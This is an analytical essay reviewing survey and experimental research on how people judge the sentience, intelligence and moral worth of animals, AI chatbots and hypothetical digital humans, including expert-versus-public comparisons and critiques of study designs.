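A difference of 0.15 on a scale six points long equals only 2.5 points on a slider from 0 to 100. The effect size of 0.30 sounds larger because it is relative to how much the difference between the two animals varied from person to person, which was only about 0.5 points (0.15 ÷ 0.30). The effect size would be 0.15 relative to the ordinary spread of the ratings, which was about 1 point. Many people made a small adjustment, and few can have decided that the animal that was going to die was mindless.

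The captions' wording, rather than a motive, might have caused the adjustment. A caption about an animal eating grass with its companions suggests that it enjoys food and company, and the 15 capacities included pleasure and tasting. A better control would describe both animals' days in the same words and change only their fate. But reading a caption gives people a much weaker motive than years of eating meat, so the experiment may greatly underestimate how much self-interest affects people's views of animal minds in everyday life.

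Self-interest of this kind probably explains little of the low sentience rating of digital humans, because nobody in the 2024 survey owned or employed one, or had to give up anything for one. It could matter more if digital humans existed and treating them well were expensive.

### Likeness to humans

People may care about beings that resemble them and also credit those beings with richer minds, without either judgement causing the other. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested how likeness affects concern. They had 1,163 Americans compare pairs of AIs and judge which would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices. The descriptions varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the probability that participants chose an AI:

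| Feature | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent, instead of not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent, instead of not at all | 22.1 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent, instead of not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, instead of no body | 15.9 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent, instead of somewhat | 8.4 |
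| Robot-like body, instead of no body | 6.6 |

A human-like body raised concern by 15.9 points and a robot-like one by 6.6, although neither description mentioned what the AI could feel. Appearance might have affected concern directly, or participants might have assumed that a human-like body comes with human-like feelings. The Emma experiment hints at a direct effect, because giving her a human-like robotic body hardly changed how much feeling people attributed to her. But the two experiments had different participants and different AIs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change only the body and measure both perceived feeling and concern.

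In the comparison of AIs, acting morally and cooperating also affected moral concern at least as much as appearance did. Neither requires the ability to suffer, which suggests that people are partly rewarding an AI for being nice.

The *Humans first* studies also had some participants choose between humans and monkeys, and others between humans and imaginary extraterrestrials called Atlans. On average, 85.3% favoured humans over monkeys, but only 60.2% favoured humans over Atlans from a species whose typical members had basic minds. Species membership alone can't explain this difference, because neither monkeys nor Atlans are human. Perhaps participants pictured the Atlans as people with odd faces, or assumed that they had more mental capacity than described. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't collect ratings of each individual's mental capacity.

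Digital humans would think and talk exactly like people, which chimpanzees don't, yet people cared much less about digital humans than about chimpanzees. So if likeness explains the 2024 ratings, it must be mainly likeness between living bodies.

### One human or a hundred dogs

Harm ratings suggest that people value some animals nearly as much as humans, but choices about whom to save suggest a larger gap. Chimpanzees scored 83.9 out of 100 for harm in the 2024 survey. When Wilks and colleagues asked adults to choose between saving one human and 100 dogs from sinking boats, 61% saved the human. (The abstract says almost all adults did, which better describes the choice between one human and one pig, where 93% did.) The study didn't include chimpanzees, but people in the survey by Higgs and colleagues objected about equally to killing chimpanzees and killing dogs.

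Choosing whether to save one individual or another shows which one a person values more, but not by how much, which a slider rating can measure. Someone who gives a chimpanzee 99 and a human 100 should save the human every time, and so should someone who gives the chimpanzee 5. Wilks and colleagues used choices partly because separate ratings let people assign high moral worth to every being.

But this doesn't explain a preference for one human over 100 dogs. If the chimpanzee rating of 83.9 were a moral weight that people could add up, two chimpanzees would count for 167.8, more than the human's 100. People who rate animals highly and still save the single human must not be adding up the ratings.

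The 2024 survey and the boat dilemmas may measure different judgments. The survey asked about harm, which suggests hurting someone, while the dilemmas were about whose life to save. Someone can consistently think that breaking a chimpanzee's arm is almost as bad as breaking a person's, but that a person's death is a far greater loss than a chimpanzee's. The predictors of people's answers support this explanation. In the survey, harm ratings were mainly associated with perceived sentience. In the dilemmas, adults who saw a larger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more strongly, and the perceived gap in sentience wasn't a significant predictor.

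Harming and rescuing also involve different duties. A parent may believe it is just as wrong to hit a stranger's child as her own, and still rescue her own first. Some people seem to think of species the same way. In later studies in *Humans first*, many participants judged that all individuals, not only humans, should put their own species first.

Choices don't give one stable exchange rate either. The Spanish adults in *Becoming Speciesist* also chose between one person and five monkeys. They were about evenly split when everyone was less smart (average 0.01) and slightly favoured the monkeys when everyone was really smart (0.16). It isn't clear why many of them chose five monkeys over a person when most of the Americans didn't choose 100 dogs over one. The story about magical snow may have made the monkeys seem more like people, or the two samples may have had different values.

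### How many animals equal one human

Another approach is to ask for the exchange rate directly. In 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 of his Tumblr followers how many animals of various kinds are equal in moral value to one adult human. A reader called Tibbar repeated the survey with 263 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and got much lower numbers, which means that the animals were worth more. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, describe both surveys and a larger one of 526 people by their organisation, Rethink Priorities. They reanalysed the data and calculated these medians:

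| | Alexander | Tibbar | Rethink Priorities | Alexander, without refusals | Rethink Priorities, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pigs | 35 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Cows | 50 | 3 | 50 | 45 | 6 |
| Chickens | 500 | 40 | 1,000 | 178 | 50 |
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 405 | 75 |

The refusals are answers from people who think that no number of animals equals a human. Alexander told such people to leave the question blank or enter 99999, and Rethink Priorities told them to write "no number". Tibbar gave no such instruction and received only seven refusals. When Sleegers and Moss leave refusals out of the Rethink Priorities data, the medians fall close to Tibbar's, which they conclude seems to resolve the disagreement.

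Refusals explain only part of the difference. Without them, the median number of cows judged equal in value to one human is still 45 in Alexander's survey, compared with 3 in Tibbar's. For pigs, the medians are 30 and 5. The samples were also very different. Among Alexander's followers, 72% were at least "sort of" vegetarian, which makes it even odder that they valued animals less. Tibbar paid only about $1.20 an hour, and some people may have rushed by typing 1 for every animal.

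Leaving out refusals also changes whose opinion the median represents. If most people refuse to give a number for lobsters, the median describes only the people who care most about lobsters. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 18.3% to 31.6% of participants refused, depending on the animal, while 14.1% to 32.8% said that one animal equals one human. As with the split over digital humans' feelings, the median describes the views of few participants.

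These answers also conflict with the slider ratings. In the Rethink Priorities survey, half of the sample said that it takes at least four chimpanzees to equal one human, or gave no number. That makes a chimpanzee worth at most 25% of a human. In the 2024 survey, the mean harm rating for chimpanzees was 83.9 and the standard deviation was 21.6, so at most about 12% of people can have rated them 25 or less. The bound is 21.6² ÷ (21.6² + 58.9²), where 58.9 is the distance from the mean down to 25. Even without a sinking boat, asking about "moral value" instead of "harm" and inviting large numbers seems to considerably reduce the value people give a chimpanzee.

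### Harming an AI for money

Hypothetical answers cost people nothing, so it is useful to see what they do when treating a being well costs them money. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o. In each round, they could harm the AI for a small bonus or give up the money. The AI vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. Participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed this one in only 1.4 of the 3 rounds. In an earlier version, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, the AI also begged people to stop, and the 394 participants harmed it in an average of 1.8 rounds.

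The average alone is weak evidence of reluctance, because people choosing at random would harm the AI in 1.5 rounds on average. Other results show that the choices weren't random. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy harmed the AI more, women and older people harmed it less, and harm became less common in later rounds. A comparison group that could earn the same bonus by pressing a button with no simulated victim would show how many rounds people skip for other reasons, such as not caring about a small sum.

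Some participants may have been concerned for the AI itself, even if they doubted that it could suffer. Someone who sees a 5% chance of real suffering might give up a few cents to avoid it, just as she might pay a little to avoid a 5% chance of hurting a stranger. Someone who believes the AI probably does feel something might make the same choice, so choices in the game don't show which of the two a participant believed.

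Others may have been protecting their self-image. A person can be sure that a machine feels nothing and still not want to be someone who ignores pleas for mercy to earn a little money. This fits Caviola's report that some people saw harming an AI as a sign of bad character. It also fits the link with psychopathy, although that link might equally have arisen because less callous people worried more about the AI.

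A third possibility is that participants didn't want to read a long description of agony, even if they didn't believe the AI was suffering. The decline in later rounds fits this explanation well, since anyone who had harmed the AI once knew what the next reply would be like. But the replies could also have made some participants feel ashamed or think that the AI might be suffering. First-round decisions are more informative because participants hadn't yet read any replies.

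Two changes to the game would help to separate these motives. Researchers could hide the AI's replies, and they could tell participants that somebody else will harm the AI unless they pay to prevent it:

| Main motive | Replies hidden | Somebody else will harm the AI, replies hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the AI | Still refuses the bonus | Pays to prevent the harm |
| Concern for one's own character | Still refuses the bonus | Has less reason to pay |
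| Dislike of the text | Takes the bonus | Has no reason to pay |

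## Whether the ratings are accurate

Ratings can be consistent without being accurate, just as a bathroom scale can read three kilos too high every time. Someone could give chimpanzees a sentience rating of 87 every month for ten years, and it wouldn't follow that chimpanzees have 87% of a human's capacity to suffer. We can check a scale with a known weight, but we have no being with a known amount of sentience to check the slider ratings against.

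For humans, the closest substitute is what they tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who calls verbal report the gold standard of evidence about consciousness and warns against guessing from other behaviour. Animals can't give such reports. Chatbots produce them easily, but *AI and Consciousness* takes seriously the possibility that their humanlike talk is empty mimicry.

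In *Changing minds about minds*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) argue that broad ratings on a scale from "not at all" to "very much" can't be right or wrong, because they don't refer to anything researchers could observe. That claim is a little too strong for the 2024 slider, which has a fixed meaning at each end. If chimpanzees feel any pain at all, a rating of 0 is wrong. But nobody knows how to find out whether 87 is closer to the truth than 60.

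### What animal researchers think

Expert opinion is the usual substitute for a direct measure. Experts know more of the indirect evidence, so a large gap between their opinions and the public's suggests that the public has missed something. Agreement is less informative, because both groups could be making the same mistake.

Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025), in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, set out to compare a nationally representative sample of 444 Americans with 100 animal researchers, because no unambiguous benchmark for accuracy exists. The paper leaves open which group might attribute more mind to animals. Research on how people humanise animals suggests that laypeople attribute too much, while research on the motivated denial of mind suggests that they attribute too little.

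The researchers seem to be the same 100 people whom Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, had surveyed. They said how many members of each of eight animal groups have emotions that shape their behaviour. Almost all of them (98%) said that most or nearly all non-human primates do. For the other groups, the share depends a lot on whether we count everyone or only those who felt confident about that group:

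| | All researchers | Confident researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Other mammals | 89% | 96% |
| Birds | 78% | 95% |
| Octopuses, squids and cuttlefish | 72% | 95% |
| Fish | 53% | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 85% |
| Insects | 25% | 45% |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 38% |

Researchers who were unsure tended to answer that the animals lack emotions. One who answered that no non-human animal is conscious explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess", though that answer is also a guess. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) describes this habit as a traditional default, in which scientists assume that animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise, and notes that some researchers now propose reversing it. If laypeople turned out to be less sceptical about reptiles than the average researcher, the two groups might differ only in what they assume when unsure.

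The answers also reveal some biases. Although 91% of the researchers said that an animal doesn't need facial expressions to have emotions, 51% admitted that facial expressions had influenced their answers. Similarly, 81% said that an animal doesn't need to be closely related to humans to have emotions, but 68% said that relatedness had influenced them. Zipple and colleagues note that the public also attributes less to animals that are more distantly related to us. So when experts and laypeople rank animals in the same order, both may be relying partly on likeness to humans.

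The sample also has problems. The researchers volunteered after seeing an email or Twitter post, so they were probably more interested in animal emotions than most of their colleagues. Graduate students made up 45% of the sample, and only 2% of respondents studied octopuses, squids or cuttlefish. Experts can also have a personal stake in the answer. LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial* points out that some people who doubt that fish are sentient depend financially on fish farming, though it adds that many sceptics have nothing to gain.

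These problems matter less for chimpanzees, because hardly any expert doubts that they have feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness* finds wide agreement among researchers that at least healthy adult mammals are conscious, although it calls "consensus" too strong a word. Many researchers therefore share the public's view that chimpanzees can suffer. But a researcher who says that nearly all primates have emotions might think that they suffer a third as much as humans or just as much, so the survey can't show whether the mean of 87.3 is too high or too low.

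### Whether people are too sceptical about animals

Leach and colleagues test whether people respond to evidence about animal minds as they should, which doesn't require a benchmark of sentience. In their first study, 401 British meat-eaters rated how likely it was that pigs have each of 16 capacities, such as empathy, planning and tool use, from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). After each answer, they saw a hint that pigs do or do not have that capacity, knowing that each hint had a two-thirds chance of being accurate. Later they rated every capacity again, without seeing their first answers.

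Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the answer each person should have reached. Suppose someone starts at 60 for empathy in pigs. In 100 situations like this, pigs would have empathy in 60, and a hint that they do would appear in 40 of those. Pigs would lack empathy in the other 40, and the same hint would appear by mistake in about 13. The hint is therefore correct in 40 of 53 cases, so the new answer should be 75. After a hint that pigs lack empathy, the same reasoning gives 20 of 47 cases, or about 43.

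Participants adjusted their ratings too little after hints that pigs have a capacity, ending 0.10 standard deviations short of the correct answer on average. After hints that pigs lack a capacity, they adjusted too much, by 0.20 standard deviations. A group of 400 vegetarians and vegans made nearly the same errors (0.12 and 0.14), so a wish to keep eating pork can't be the main cause.

A second study tested whether people simply distrusted the encouraging hints, by asking 406 meat-eaters how often they thought each kind of hint was accurate. They thought hints that pigs have a capacity were accurate 74% of the time, compared with 66% for hints that pigs lack one, but still raised their ratings by less than that trust implied. This time they didn't lower their ratings significantly too much after discouraging hints, so the reluctance to raise ratings after encouraging ones is the more consistent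 finding.

The last study asked 600 people about the "trablans", an invented group from a Pacific island. Half of the participants read that trablans were surprisingly intelligent animals, and half that they were surprisingly unintelligent humans. After hints that trablans have a capacity, ratings of the humans were about right, while ratings of the animals were 0.19 standard deviations too low. After hints that trablans lack a capacity, ratings were too low for both, by 0.18 standard deviations for the humans and 0.34 for the animals. About half of the 0.34 error therefore seems unrelated to trablans being described as animals.

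This is good evidence of a small bias in how people use information about animals, but weaker evidence for the conclusion in the paper's subtitle, that people are too sceptical about animal sentience. The method treats everyone's first answer as a legitimate starting point, however wrong it is. Someone who begins almost certain that pigs have a sense of morality, and then adjusts correctly, counts as accurate. Someone who starts far too high could end up closer to the truth by ignoring an encouraging hint. Also, only about five of the 16 capacities are feelings, and the rest include learning, spatial reasoning and tool use.

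Leach and colleagues' third study allows a cruder check on the starting points, because it used statements with known answers. Some of the 610 participants judged statements about pigs, and others judged the same statements about dogs. For example, it's true that both animals can remember where food is in a complicated maze, and false that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Before any hints, people thought the statements that credited the animal with a mind were, on average, 63.9% likely to be true for dogs and 55.9% for pigs. If the answers were the same for both animals, as they are in the published examples, at least one of these averages must be inaccurate.

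The design also had equal numbers of true and false statements. If half of the statements that credited the animal with a mind were true, the ideal average was 50%, and people were slightly too generous to pigs and clearly too generous to dogs. The same people can therefore look too sceptical by one standard and too credulous by another. The comparison with 50% doesn't refute the main finding, because the average depends on which false statements the researchers invented.

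### Reading human feelings into animals

People may also make the opposite mistake and too readily see themselves in other beings. They attribute intentions even to simple shapes moving on a screen, and Leach and colleagues cite studies in which people who felt lonely saw their pets as more sentient. A dog owner who takes a lowered head for guilt could be making this mistake.

Animal researchers seem to worry more about overlooking animals' emotions than about imagining them. Zipple and colleagues found that 89% saw a risk in failing to consider animals' emotions, 49% saw a risk of wrongly projecting human experience onto animals when discussing them, and 39% saw both risks. One person can make both mistakes, for example by wrongly seeing guilt in her dog and underestimating the pain of a hooked fish.

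Chiarella and colleagues suggest a "double bias", in which people attribute too little consciousness to animals and too much to chatbots. They base the claim about chatbots partly on Colombatto and Fleming's finding that two-thirds of Americans gave ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating. That claim is doubtful as a description of the average person. The median rating in the later survey was 6 out of 100, and Ladak and Caviola's participants put ChatGPT far below an ant. Some people gave high ratings, which may well be too high, but the public as a whole doesn't rank chatbots above animals.

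Their recommendation to replace a single scale for minds with a profile is more useful. One such profile, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch and others developed for animals, has five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of emotional evaluation, unity of experience, connection of experiences over time, and a sense of self. Experiments can provide evidence on some of these. For instance, biologists can study emotional evaluation by testing whether an animal will put up with something unpleasant to get a reward. Surveys could ask about the same dimensions, which would at least show where public beliefs differ from the evidence, although no experiment would convert the profile into a number out of 100.

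### Experts and the public on digital minds

There is no equivalent of the animal researchers for digital humans, because nobody has studied one. Surveys have instead compared forecasts about conscious computers in general. Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, and 825 US adults, how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These were the median answers in May 2024:

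| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Already exist in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The researchers were significantly less likely to think that such systems will never exist, but the two groups' overall forecasts didn't differ significantly. Both groups were unsure whether we would recognise a conscious AI, giving a median chance of 60% that we would.

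The 67 experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave similar forecasts in early 2025, with median probabilities of 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The question they answered was stricter in that it counted only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, but broader in that it included brain simulations.

Experts and the public differ widely only when surveys ask whether digital minds are possible at all. The experts' median probability is 90%, while about a quarter of the public say digital minds are possible. But a median probability can't be compared directly with the share of people who said yes. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the forecasts, since anyone who sees a 60% chance of conscious AI by 2100 must think it possible. How far the public disagrees with the experts therefore depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

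The experts' 90% also can't serve as the correct answer on the 2024 slider, where the public's mean was 53.7, because it is a probability and answers on the slider are degrees of capacity. To compare them, we would need to know how likely the experts think an exact simulation of a person is to be conscious, and how much they think it could suffer if it were. They consider brain simulations the type of computer most likely to have experiences, but the chance for any one type can't exceed the 90% for computers in general. If an expert gives the simulation a 90% chance of being conscious and thinks that, if conscious, it could suffer as much as a human, the expected capacity is 90 out of 100. If she thinks it could suffer only half as much, the expected capacity is 45, below the public's mean.

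### Who counts as an expert

Caviola and Saad recruited participants for *Futures with Digital Minds* through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations. The 67 participants included 18 digital-minds researchers and 18 specialists in AI research and policy, along with philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters. Four reported no specific expertise. This recruitment probably biased the sample towards people who believe in digital minds.

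Caviola and Saad acknowledge this. They say they wanted informed reasons from people who had thought hard about the subject rather than a representative poll, and they put more weight on the written explanations than on the numbers. They refer readers to Dreksler and colleagues for a more representative sample of AI researchers. This is a good defence of the survey, but it also means nobody should use the 90% as a standard for judging the public's answers.

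Even so, selection may not have raised the 90% by much. The median AI researcher in the larger survey gave a 10% chance that conscious AI will never exist, which implies at least a 90% chance that it is possible. Researchers were selected for that survey because of their AI publications, not an interest in digital minds, although those with such an interest may have been more willing to respond. A more serious problem is that knowing how AI systems work doesn't make researchers experts on what consciousness requires. Neuroscientists who study animal pain might give very different answers.

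The experts also predicted that the public will greatly underestimate how much digital minds can feel. They may be right, but their prediction assumes their own estimates are roughly correct.

### Intelligence has tests but no unit

Intelligence should be easier to check than sentience, because researchers can observe what an animal does. They can test whether a chimpanzee remembers where food is or can work out how to use a tool. It is harder to express the results as a percentage of a human's intelligence.

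An overall intelligence score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no experiment can settle which weights are right. In an invented example, chimpanzees score 100% of the human average on a memory test, 60% on a tool test and 10% on a language test. The plain average is 57%, almost exactly the public's mean rating of 57.2. If language counts for half of the total and the other two tests for a quarter each, the result is 45%. If memory counts for half instead, it is 67.5%.

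The percentages for each test are arbitrary too. If a typical person can solve all 20 puzzles in a test and a chimpanzee solves 10, the chimpanzee scores 50%. Adding 20 harder puzzles that only the person can solve lowers its score to 25%, though the chimpanzee is no less clever. A rating of 57 can't be straightforwardly false the way a claim that chimpanzees can't use tools at all can be.

### Rating a digital human below 100

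For digital humans, the vignette seems to supply the missing benchmark, since it stipulates that they can suffer exactly as much as biological humans. But whether a lower rating is an error depends on how the respondent understood the question. If she thought it was about what would be true in the imagined world, the correct answer is 100 and a rating of 50 is a mistake. If she thought it was about her own opinion, she could accept that the copy is exact and still reasonably doubt that it would suffer.

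*AI and Consciousness* supports that doubt, arguing that we don't know whether AI systems can be conscious and that experience might depend on biological processes that silicon chips could never replicate. Some reasons for doubting that a chatbot has feelings don't apply to an exact simulation of a brain, but this one does. Someone who gives a rating of 50 because she can't decide whether biology matters is about as unsure as many philosophers are.

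A rating near 0 is harder to defend than a rating of 100. To give it, a respondent must set aside the stipulation and be almost certain that no simulation could feel anything, a certainty that current evidence doesn't justify. A respondent who answered 100 may only have been following the text. The mean of 53.7 looks like a sensible expression of ignorance, but the spread of the answers suggests that many people chose numbers far from the middle, and they may have felt quite sure.

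The mean intelligence rating of 76.6 for digital humans is harder to justify than their mean sentience rating. A simulation with exactly the same mechanisms and functions as a human brain would learn, reason and solve problems as well as the original. People can doubt that it would experience anything, but that doesn't imply that it would reason any worse. Respondents who rated digital humans as less intelligent than a typical person probably made a mistake, unless they doubted that such a copy could exist or took "intelligent" to include understanding or feeling.
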